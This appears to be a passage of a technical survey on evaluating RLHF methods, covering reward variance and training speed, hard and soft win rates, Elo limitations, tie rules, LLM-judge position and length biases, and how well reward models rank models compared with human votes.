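A policy can also lower its variance by giving nearly the same answer every time, and reinforcement learning tends to push models toward this. *VCRL* (2025) tracked entropy, which measures how random a model's choice of each token is, during training with GRPO. This reinforcement learning algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt. Entropy fell below 0.1 within 50 steps and stayed very low, so the model had largely stopped trying alternatives.

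Repeating an answer is harmless when a question has one right answer, but it is a drawback when someone asks for cat names or when a model has to stand in for a population of people. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compared models with human survey respondents. When two questions differed only in wording, people gave matching answers about 85% of the time, one model about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Models that simulate respondents should vary as people do, so being more consistent than people makes them worse at the task.

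Reward variance is a poor measure of diversity, though. Four very different poems can all score 3, while two almost identical proofs can get different scores because one contains a small mistake. An evaluator who cares about diversity has to measure it in the answers themselves.

Low variance also reduces the gain from best-of-n. With normally distributed scores, the best of four answers scores about one standard deviation above the mean on average. Of the two methods with a mean of 3, the one with a standard deviation of 1 would reach about 4.0 with best-of-4, while the one with a standard deviation of 0.5 would reach about 3.5. If the reward model picks well, the higher-variance method may therefore be better for a product that generates several answers and picks one, even though the steadier method may be better for a product that generates only one.

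### Why training needs variance

Research on training usually considers high reward variance good. Razin and colleagues make the best-developed argument for this in their study of what makes a reward model effective for training. They compute reward variance within each prompt, using the policy's answers before reinforcement learning begins, and average it over the training prompts.

They consider how long a policy takes to raise its expected reward by some fixed amount when it learns by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. They prove that

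training time ≥ C × (average within-prompt variance)^(−1/3)

The factor C depends on the desired increase, the penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the maximum answer length, and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time, and cutting it to a thousandth makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the proxy reward, which is the score used for training, and the gold reward, a separate score that the experimenter treats as the truth.

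Suppose a policy chooses between two answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores the better one 1 and the worse one 0. The reward variance is 0.25, and the gradient is fairly large because moving a little probability to the better answer noticeably raises the expected reward. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.50 instead, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but the variance is only 0.000025 and the gradient is a hundred times smaller, because the same shift in probability barely raises the expected reward.

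A large language model has a vast number of possible answers, and an excellent one contributes little to the reward variance or the gradient if the policy almost never produces it. The variance and the gradient depend mainly on how well the reward model separates the answers the policy is already likely to give.

When the reward variance is low, the gradient is small at the start, and the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. The gradient therefore can't grow fast, and the policy stays near its starting point for a long time. Most of the proof goes toward ruling out fast growth, because training might not be slow if a small initial gradient grew quickly after a few steps.

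The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, while real training uses noisy estimates from a few samples. It guarantees slow progress when variance is low, but doesn't imply fast progress when variance is high. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on models that reason about images as well as text, provides a partial converse for a simple form of policy gradient by showing that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance.

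VCRL applies this idea by choosing training prompts according to the variance of their rewards. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance is highest on prompts that the model gets right half the time. Prompts it always or never solves have zero variance, so the model can't learn from them this way.

### The experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback prompts with several reward models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five of the proxy reward models on different mixtures of the dataset's answers and the policy's own. They made a sixth by dividing the gold reward's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This didn't change how answers to the same prompt ranked, but it left almost no difference between their scores on those prompts.

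The five trained reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 and correctly ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers. The shrunken gold reward ranked all of the pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.111, and training on it raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. Even the unaltered gold reward, with a variance of 0.256, led to slower improvement than one of the proxy reward models for the first couple of epochs.

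The team repeated the experiment with a smaller Pythia model under three sets of conditions. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each reward model's starting variance and the rise in reward after one epoch.

| Policy and conditions | Rise in proxy reward | Rise in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.941 | 0.409 |
| Pythia 1B, first fine-tuned on UltraFeedback answers | 0.662 | 0.259 |
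| Pythia 1B, with a different gold reward | 0.887 | 0.391 |

Variance predicted the proxy reward well in most of these experiments, but it correlated strongly with the gold reward, which is what matters, only for the larger model. Each correlation comes from only a few reward models, including one whose variance the team deliberately reduced, so the exact values should be given little weight. Razin and colleagues attribute the weaker results in the third row to the reward models having similar variances. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold reward better than variance alone in every row, with correlations of 0.940, 0.892, 0.286 and 0.732.

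Four publicly available reward models showed the same limit. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward each time, but it was the least accurate on the policies' own answers. On a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it raised the gold reward by 0.108, the least of the four, while the reward model with the lowest variance raised it by 0.176, the most.

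### The scale of the variance

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², but Razin and colleagues doubt that this would fix slow training. The gradient estimates from low-variance rewards may be mostly noise, and scaling up the rewards would amplify that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, scaling didn't change the trends. It also weakens the penalty for drifting from the reference policy relative to the reward, which changes the objective.

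To compare reward models fairly, the team divided each model's scores by the standard deviation of its scores for 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, so a reported variance of 0.630 means that about 63% of the variation was within prompts. But prompt offsets change the total variance and therefore this share. In the example with two prompts, the offset raises the within-prompt share from 31% to 100% without changing any preference.

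To check whether their result depended on how they scaled the scores, Razin and colleagues divided them by the typical within-prompt spread instead. The original variances still correlated at 0.936 with the rise in proxy reward and at 0.279 with the rise in gold reward. This supports the finding, but the new scaling gave every reward model the same average variance at the start, so average variance can't explain the remaining differences in speed. The distribution of variance across prompts may also matter, since the flattened reward model had almost no variance on half of them.

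### Before and after training

Razin and colleagues' result is compatible with the case for low variance in a finished model, because it concerns the policy before training. At that stage, high variance means that the reward model's scores separate the policy's better answers from its worse ones, so the policy has something to learn from. Training then moves probability towards the better answers, which tends to reduce the variance. In the case with two answers scoring 1 and 0, if training raises the probability of the better answer from 50% to 95%, the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.05.

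Razin and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with only supervised fine-tuning, within-prompt variance was 50–64% of the total, depending on the reward model. For Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had already received much more training, it was 26–34%.

The two views conflict when a finished model is the starting point for another round of training. A policy whose answers all score about the same is pleasant to use, but the reward model it was trained with provides little signal for improving it further. Further training would need harder prompts or a reward model that can distinguish between answers the old one scored alike.

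## Pairwise win rates: how they are computed and when they disagree with the mean

Mean reward and reward variance both depend on the reward model's units, but a win rate depends only on which of two answers to the same prompt scored higher. Doubling every score, or adding a constant to every score on one prompt, doesn't change it. A win rate is also easier to interpret, because most people can understand "A's answer scored higher on 60% of prompts" but need to know the reward model to make much sense of "A's mean reward was 0.4 higher".

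Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, set two conditions for a measure when preference comparisons are the only data. For one prompt and one fixed answer from each side, the measure must rise with the probability that the judge prefers A's answer. It must also weight prompts and answers by how often they occur. They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions are those that apply a strictly increasing function to this preference probability and average the result over prompts and answers.

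With no transformation, that average is the ordinary win rate. If the function is the log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the average is the gap in mean reward. The theorem therefore permits mean reward, but only under this assumption about preferences, which the win rate doesn't need.

### Hard and soft win rates

A reward model offers two ways to compute a win rate. The hard version counts wins, with a tie worth half. Over m prompts, with one answer per method,

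hard win rate of A = (number of prompts A wins + ½ × number of ties) / m

The soft version first turns each score gap into a Bradley-Terry probability and then averages the probabilities:

soft win rate of A = (1/m) × the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) over all prompts

where d is A's score minus B's on that prompt. Under both versions, A's rate and B's rate add up to 100%, and a method compared with itself gets 50%.

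Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used the soft version in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with several reinforcement learning methods and compared each result with the same model before that training, on 1,000 held-out prompts. A larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scored both answers, and the win rate was the average Bradley-Terry probability. The same reward model also simulated the human choices used in training, so the win rate measures how well each method learned the reward model's preferences.

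### A disagreement between the three numbers

Suppose A outscores B by 0.1 on nine prompts and loses by 2 on the tenth.

| | Each of the first nine prompts | Tenth prompt | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score minus B's | 0.1 | −2 | −0.11 on average |
| Hard win for A | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Probability that a judge prefers A | 52.5% | 11.9% | 48.4% |

A wins easily on the hard win rate, loses narrowly on the soft one and has the lower mean. The hard win rate is how often the reward model scores A higher. The soft win rate estimates how often a judge would choose A's answer if the reward model's probabilities are right. The difference in means is A's average lead or deficit, so one large loss can outweigh many small wins.

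The hard win rate counts a 52.5% chance of winning as a full win. The reward model gives A only that chance on each of the first nine prompts, so someone who reads "A wins 90% of the time" and imagines nine readers out of ten choosing A, as most probably will, overestimates A's advantage. The hard win rate also falls outside Zhang and Ranganath's family, because a function that treats 52% and 99% alike is not strictly increasing. Individual human verdicts don't have this problem. Each verdict is a win or loss drawn from the underlying probability, so the average of many verdicts estimates the soft win rate.

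Unlike the hard win rate, the soft win rate depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying all the scores in the example by ten would change the gaps to 1 and −20 and raise A's soft win rate from 48% to 66%. The hard win rate is safer with a regression model, because a one-point gap on a helpfulness scale is not a log-odds.

Hard and soft win rates also differ from the mean in how they treat very bad answers. In the earlier example, A scored 0.1 higher on 490 prompts and 10 lower on the other ten. Its mean was 0.10 lower, its hard win rate was 98%, and its soft win rate was 51.4%. Making the ten bad answers even worse would lower the mean further but hardly change the soft win rate, because a prompt can't contribute less than zero to it.

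In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) took six systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone and appended long random strings to 5% of the outputs. Two scores based on the distance from a correct answer put the damaged versions near the bottom, while the ranking from pairwise comparisons stayed largely the same. The pairwise ranking is more informative if the damage comes from a formatting bug that is quick to fix, but the mean is more informative if users will receive those outputs.

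Zhang and Ranganath show that if the Bradley-Terry formula holds exactly, a single policy maximises every measure in their family, against every opponent, so the measures agree on which policy is best. Real evaluations compare methods that are some way from that optimum, and the order of two such methods can depend on the measure.

### Choosing the opponent

A win rate compares two policies, so it depends on the choice of opponent. The reference policy is the natural opponent for testing whether alignment helped at all. Asghari and colleagues used it, as did *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which used a GPT model to judge policies trained on UltraFeedback against the initial language model. But a method that beats the reference policy on 88% of prompts is not necessarily better than one that beats it on 85%.

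Computing a win rate against a rival method directly tests which of the two is better, which is the main question in most papers. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* does this by comparing a policy trained with its own reward model with policies trained with two other reward models. This approach requires a separate comparison for every pair of methods.

Using the dataset's chosen answers as the opponent requires no extra generation, but UltraFeedback's are now too weak to be useful. Cui and colleagues compared best-of-n results for different values of n against a fixed outside model, text-davinci-003. This works only while the outside model can still win some comparisons.

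In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of opponent affects model rankings. They used each of 22 models as the common opponent on Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark of 750 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from a full round robin, in which every model meets every other. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair the same way. With the language model DeepSeek-V3 as judge, tau was 0.957 when the opponent was the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B and 0.818 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set.

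The reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so the results on those prompts couldn't distinguish the other models. A very weak opponent causes the same problem because every model beats it on many prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an opponent of middling strength for leaderboards, and no common opponent when there are three models or fewer. That advice fits many alignment papers, which compare only a handful of methods and could compare them directly.

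### Cycles

Ranking methods by their win rates against one opponent also assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. A single reward model can't produce a cycle on one prompt, because it ranks responses by a numerical score, but it can produce one across several prompts, as this constructed example shows.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
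| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on prompts 1 and 3, B beats C on prompts 1 and 2, and C beats A on prompts 2 and 3. The hard win rates therefore form a cycle, with each method winning 67% of the time against the next. All three methods tie on mean reward. Using soft win rates lowers the 67% to 52.7% in each comparison, but the cycle remains.

An evaluator who used A as the common opponent would rank C first and B last. With B as the opponent, A would rank first and C last, and with C as the opponent, B would rank first and A last. Three papers that each used a different opponent could therefore report rankings that all contradict one another, even if none of the papers contained an error.

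Complete cycles seem to be rare among real models, but a model's rank often depends on which model serves as the common opponent. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. On single prompts, its preferences contradicted one another in 4–8% of the sets of three models examined, most often when the three were similar in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the figure was 21–23%. After averaging over prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contained no full cycles, but only 20% of the models kept the same rank when each of the 20 took its turn as the common opponent.

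Comparing every pair of methods in a full round robin reduces this dependence. In Xu and colleagues' test, it also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's human votes, raising Kendall's tau from 0.821 to 0.863. In the three-prompt example, a round robin gives every method an average win rate of 50%, which agrees with the means.

### What Elo scores assume

Papers that compare many models often turn their win rates into Elo scores, a system that Arpad Elo designed for chess. If A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the predicted probability that A wins is

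P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A method that leads another by 400 Elo points has 10 to 1 odds of winning a comparison between them. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with one Bradley-Terry point equal to about 174 Elo points. Elo gives each method one rating, whereas a reward model scores each answer.

Elo gives each method a single rating, which is a strong assumption because it forces the odds to multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B beats C 70% of the time (odds of 2.33), then under Elo A must beat C 77.8% of the time (odds of 3.5). Elo also can't represent cycles, so in the three-prompt example it gives all three methods the same rating and predicts 50% for comparisons that actually end 67 to 33.

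Elo can misrank players even without a cycle. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, describe a case in which the best player narrowly beats everyone else while the second-best beats the third by a wide margin. Suppose, for example, that A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A wins 55% overall and B wins 70%, so if every pair meets equally often, Elo rates B above A even though A beats B more often than not.

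The usual way of calculating Elo adds a further problem. It starts every model at the same rating and updates after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of each step. Recent games should count for more in chess because players improve and decline, but a finished language model doesn't change. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 comparisons between two models and then shuffled the order of the results. When one model's true win rate was close to 50%, a single ordering often put the wrong model ahead, and larger values of K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orderings made the ratings much more stable. Order doesn't matter if the Bradley-Terry formula is fitted to all the comparisons at once, as Xu and colleagues did.

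### Sampling error

A hard win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of about ±4.4 percentage points on 500 prompts and ±2.2 points on UltraFeedback's 2,000 test prompts.

An evaluator needs enough comparisons to have a good chance of getting an interval that excludes 50% when a real difference exists. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if the true win rate is 55%, 617 untied comparisons give an 80% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the true rate is 60%, 153 are enough. Comparing two methods through a common opponent takes more prompts, because a prompt on which both methods get the same verdict doesn't help distinguish them. Depending on the opponent, getting 617 usable comparisons then takes between 1,012 and 1,372 prompts, more than Arena-Hard has.

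Soft win rates lose less information than hard ones. In the earlier example, A leads by 0.15 points on average over 500 prompts, and its hard win rate of 54% is weaker evidence of an advantage than the mean. Its soft win rate would be about 52.7%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. This is lower than 54% but stronger evidence, because it is 2.2 standard errors above 50%, about as many as the mean lead is above zero.

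### Ties and near-ties

Tie rules can change a reported win rate far more than sampling error does. Suppose A wins on 200 prompts, loses on 150 and ties on 150.

| Rule | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A tie counts as half a win for each | 55% | 45% |
| A tie counts as a win for neither | 40% | 30% |
| Leave ties out | 57.1% | 42.9% |

All three rules are in use. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for rating AI agents, calls counting a tie as half a win the standard approximation. It also counts a verdict of "both unacceptable" as a tie, so two bad answers affect the rating just as two excellent ones do. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) rounds scores to three decimals and counts a tie as a win for neither side. This made little difference in its main results, where at most 6 of 189 pairs tied on any benchmark, but one excluded task, on which five entries scored a perfect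 1.000, would have added ten tied pairs. Under this rule, a method can score below 50% and still be ahead, so a reader who doesn't know the rule may wrongly conclude that it is behind.

Reward models rarely give exactly equal scores to different answers, but they often give nearly equal ones. In the ten-prompt example, suppose the evaluator treats any gap below 0.2 as a tie. A then has nine ties and one loss, and its hard win rate falls from 90% to 45%. No threshold is obviously correct, but reporting the win rate with and without one is an easy way to check whether the result depends on tiny gaps.

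*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that a draw means two models are equally good. It studied three sets of human votes from Chatbot Arena, where 30–40% of comparisons were draws. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly mattered. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings gave slightly better predictions of later results, even though those results included draws.

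A larger share of easy prompts in a dataset can therefore pull a win rate towards 50%. If the evaluator in the table added 500 prompts that both methods answered perfectly, A's rate under the half-win rule would fall from 55% to 52.5%, even though its responses to the original prompts had not changed. Leaving ties out avoids this, but it hides how often the choice between the methods makes no difference to the user. Reporting the counts of wins, ties and losses lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer.

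### Language models as judges

The points above apply to any judge, but different judges make different errors. Unlike a reward model, an LLM judge is usually given both answers together, and its choice may depend on their order.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench in spring 2026, showing them each pair in both orders. They measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. With Qwen 3 8B as the judge, two equally good methods could appear to differ by 69 to 31 if one always had the favoured position. Repeating the test wouldn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges, because a judge that always favours the same position is perfectly consistent.

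Order effects also vary with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs from a summarisation benchmark, the same model changed its verdict with the order on 908 pairs, and on 794 of them it chose whichever answer came second. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that evaluators should check the judge on their own prompts.

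The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders. Xu and colleagues average the two results, while *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records a win only if both verdicts agree. Averaging removes the advantage of position but pulls the win rate toward 50%. Suppose the order decides the verdict on 40% of prompts and A wins 60% of the rest in both orders. Averaging gives A 56%. Requiring agreement gives A 36% and B 24%, and the remaining 40% are ties, so the win rate again depends on how ties are counted. Xu and colleagues found that letting the judge declare ties itself strengthened the order effect and produced more contradictions.

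Length is the other well-known bias. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. The judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with the baseline's, and the benchmark averages the judge's probabilities into a soft win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change this rate. GPT-4 Turbo has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition, but asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

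Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

probability that the model wins = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(standardised length difference) + prompt term)

The logistic function is the one in the Bradley-Terry formula. The model term represents general quality, the prompt term accounts for prompts that favor one model, and φ measures how much length affects the judge's choice. Because tanh flattens out, a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recompute the win rate.

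In a hypothetical example, the model term is 0.2, the prompt term is zero, φ is 0.8, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The full formula gives the answer a 69% chance of winning, which falls to 55% without the length term.

With this correction, the win rates for concise and detailed GPT-4 Turbo moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, which is decent evidence that the correction removed more bias than real quality. It may still remove some real quality. If a method writes longer answers because it includes a necessary warning, removing the length term also removes part of that benefit from its win rate.

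Newer judges may need the correction less. In Norman and colleagues' test, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. That is surprisingly low, since better answers are often somewhat longer, and the test used only one set of instructions to the judges. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found a mild preference for length in its own evaluation, where the longer answer won 53.7% of about 149,000 comparisons. Neither evaluation tested a method that had learned to write at great length, so it is still worth reporting average lengths beside the win rates.

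LLM judges agree with people fairly well on clear cases. On MT-Bench, the best judges matched about 85% of the human verdicts after Norman and colleagues excluded the pairs that people called ties. The highest kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.51. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, so correcting for chance explains only part of the drop. The rest probably comes from the ties, on which judges and people often differ.

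### People as judges

For a small human comparison in the HelpSteer project, Wang and colleagues recruited 12 volunteers with at least an undergraduate education in computer science or a related field. The volunteers saw three models' answers to the 80 opening questions of MT-Bench in random order and ranked them without knowing which model wrote which. Each volunteer took 20 questions, so three people ranked the answers to each question. One model was trained on HelpSteer with SteerLM, one was Meta's Llama 2 Chat, and one was trained with PPO on another preference dataset.

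| | Against SteerLM | Against Llama 2 Chat | Against the PPO model | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerLM | – | 57.5% | 62.9% | 1050 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 42.5% | – | 49.2% | 979 |
| PPO model | 37.1% | 50.8% | – | 971 |

The PPO model narrowly beats Llama 2 Chat in direct comparisons but has a lower Elo score. Wang and colleagues averaged their ratings over 10,000 repetitions to account for the order of comparisons, so order is unlikely to be the cause. The effect that Bertrand and colleagues describe is a more likely cause. Llama 2 Chat lost less heavily to SteerLM than the PPO model did, and it won 45.9% of its comparisons overall, against 44.0% for the PPO model.

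The volunteers agreed only modestly, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.383. If this figure refers to choices between two answers, where chance agreement is about half, two volunteers would have picked the same answer about 69% of the time. A single person's choice is therefore a noisy measurement, although human verdicts avoid the biases specific to a reward model or an LLM judge.

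GPT-4's scores showed a larger difference between the two weaker models than the volunteers' judgments did. GPT-4 graded answers to the same questions and their follow-ups from 1 to 10, and the averages were 7.54 for SteerLM, 7.21 for the PPO model and 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat. The volunteers read only the first answers, which may account for some of the discrepancy.

The study is also too small to settle the order of the two weaker models. Each win rate rests on 240 judgements, three for each of 80 questions. The 95% interval would be about ±6 points if all 240 judgements were independent, and about ±11 if the three people ranking each question always agreed. SteerLM's lead over the PPO model can be distinguished from chance under both assumptions, but its lead over Llama 2 Chat can be only under the first. The PPO model's 0.8-point lead over Llama 2 Chat can't be distinguished from chance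 under either assumption.

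## Do reward models agree with people well enough to rank methods?

The HelpSteer volunteers made 240 judgements per pair of models and couldn't settle the order of the two weaker ones. A reward model can replace the volunteers only if it ranks methods as people would. There is decent evidence that reward models agree with people about individual answers, but much less evidence about whether they rank methods as people do.

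### From UltraRM to current reward models

In 2023 Cui and colleagues trained UltraRM, a reward model that matched people's choices 66.8% of the time on average when trained on UltraFeedback alone and 71.0% when human-labelled data was added. They also tested it on AlpacaEval with best-of-n, using UltraRM to pick the best of several answers from UltraLM, a 13-billion-parameter chat model. UltraLM's win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 76.5% with a single answer to 84.6% with the better of two and 91.5% with the best of 16.

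If UltraRM's scores had been noise, choosing responses by them would have left the win rate at about 76.5%, so the scores contained information about quality. However, GPT-4 both judged the responses and labelled UltraFeedback, so some of the gain may come from UltraRM having learned GPT-4's specific preferences.

Reward models have improved a lot since then. On RewardBench 2, a model usually has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score about 25%. In results that Malik and colleagues reported in 2025, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1%. General models acting as judges did slightly worse, with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.5% for Claude Opus 4.

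Reward models are less accurate when they predict people's votes. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, and the best one matched 66.6% of them. An ensemble of LLM judges matched 68.6%. Part of the shortfall is due to voters disagreeing with one another. If two people pick the same answer on 69% of pairs, which is plausible for the HelpSteer volunteers, and their disagreements are spread evenly across pairs, then even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single vote about 81% of the time.

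### Which errors average out

An accuracy of 66% sounds too low for ranking anything, but it can be enough. Suppose people prefer method A's answer to method B's on a share w of prompts. The reward model agrees with them on a share a of the prompts where they prefer A, and on a share b of the prompts where they prefer B. Then

A's win rate according to the reward model = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

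The first term counts the prompts where people and the reward model both prefer A, and the second counts those where only the reward model does. In this constructed example, people prefer A on 60% of prompts.

| | Agreement where people prefer A | Agreement where people prefer B | Overall accuracy | A's win rate by reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread errors | 66% | 66% | 66% | 53.2% |
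| Errors that all favour B | 67% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

The less accurate reward model ranks the two methods correctly. It lowers A's win rate from 60% to 53.2%, but using more prompts makes up for that. With 500 prompts it would put A ahead about 92% of the time, and with 2,000 almost always. The more accurate reward model puts B ahead, and using more prompts only makes that wrong result look more certain.

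The reward model's errors favor one method when the methods' responses differ in a trait that the model scores too highly. Length is the obvious candidate because alignment training often changes it, but formatting and stock opening phrases are also candidates.

A reward model's ranking can also depend on which language model wrote the answer. Malik and colleagues collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and compared how reward models with different base models ranked them. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (the Allen Institute's family, derived from Llama) each ranked answers from their own family somewhat higher than the other reward models did. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's answers even more.

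The effect is slight, and most of it should cancel out when every method starts from the same model. It may not cancel out if one method learns from its own answers while another learns from answers by a different model family. A close result between those two methods could then depend on the reward model's base model.

### Accuracy and rank correlation on human votes

Frick and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. They used 16,038 Chatbot Arena comparisons in which 6,120 people judged answers from 20 language models. For each reward model, they calculated accuracy on the votes, excluding ties. They also used the reward model to rank the 20 language models and compared that order with the voters' order, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

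The table compares six reward models with a rule that always picks the longer answer. The third column gives accuracy on the comparisons where people chose the shorter answer.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Accuracy where people chose the shorter answer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% | 0.93 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% | 0.81 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0% | 39.8% | 0.65 |
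| Longer answer wins | 59.8% | 6.1% | 0.34 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 62.7% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 54.0% | 0.69 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 54.5% | 0.95 |

The Skywork model had the lowest accuracy of any scorer in the study, below the length rule, but the highest rank correlation of any reward model. Someone choosing a reward model by accuracy would have picked Eurus over Skywork and got a much worse ranking of the methods.

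The third column suggests that length bias is one reason. Skywork's accuracy hardly drops when people chose the shorter answer, so its many errors seem to have little to do with length and can average out over the roughly 1,600 comparisons that involve each language model. Eurus loses 22 points when people chose the shorter answer, and errors that favor length repeatedly benefit the wordier language models. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because OffsetBias loses only five points and still ranks the language models poorly, while Starling ranks them fairly well despite losing 24.

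In a shorter account of *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit tasks that rank individual answers, such as training, while rank correlation may suit tasks that rank models. That seems right, and it makes rank correlation more relevant for comparing alignment methods.

The 0.95 correlation was measured across 20 language models ranging from Llama 3 8B to GPT-4o, which are easy to rank because the gaps between them are large. Methods applied to the same starting model usually produce much smaller gaps, so the correlation gives less support for ranking methods with reward models than it seems to.

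In a second experiment, Frick and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct nine times on the same 8,000 prompts, with 16 sampled answers per prompt. They changed only the reward model that labelled the answers. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained models and three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which.

The nine trained models scored between 1,172 and 1,216 on Chatbot Arena's Elo-like scale, a gap at which the best would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The model they all started from scored 1,178, higher than four of the nine. With about 2,000 comparisons per model, each rating had a 95% interval of roughly ±10 points, so even human votes couldn't separate many of the models with neighbouring ratings. A reward model that orders GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B correctly may still be unable to rank models this close together.

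The agreement also varies with the type of prompt. Starling's rank correlation was 0.89 on coding prompts and 0.61 on easy ones, while Eurus's was 0.78 on coding prompts and 0.46 on easy ones. Each category has fewer votes than the full set, so part of this variation is noise. Still, a high correlation on coding prompts doesn't establish that a reward model can rank models well on UltraFeedback, where about half of the prompts are requests for information.

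A reward model's ranking ability also had almost no connection with how well it worked for training. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked best among the reward models, but the model trained with it scored 1,173, slightly below its score before training. Accuracy on individual votes predicted the training results best, with a correlation of 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that training can exploit any area where a reward model is weak. These results come from nine reward models and one training method, so the exact correlations are very uncertain.

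### What the RewardBench scores measure

Most papers that justify their choice of reward model with a benchmark score cite some version of RewardBench. The first version, from 2024, has two problems.

Frick and colleagues object that earlier reward-model benchmarks often create wrong answers artificially, by altering a good answer or changing the prompt to force a mistake. RewardBench's coding examples, for instance, pair correct programs with buggy versions. A reward model could learn to recognise these planted errors and still miss the ones that language models make on their own.

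The other is saturation. Several reward models had passed 90% by late 2024, which made them hard to tell apart. The same models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions agreed less well for other teams' reward models than for their own, and they suspect that developers had been tuning their models to the first version. In the DPO experiment, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse trained models. This could be chance, since the experiment used nine reward models that were all near the top of the benchmark, but the result gives no reason to prefer a 94% model to a 91% one.

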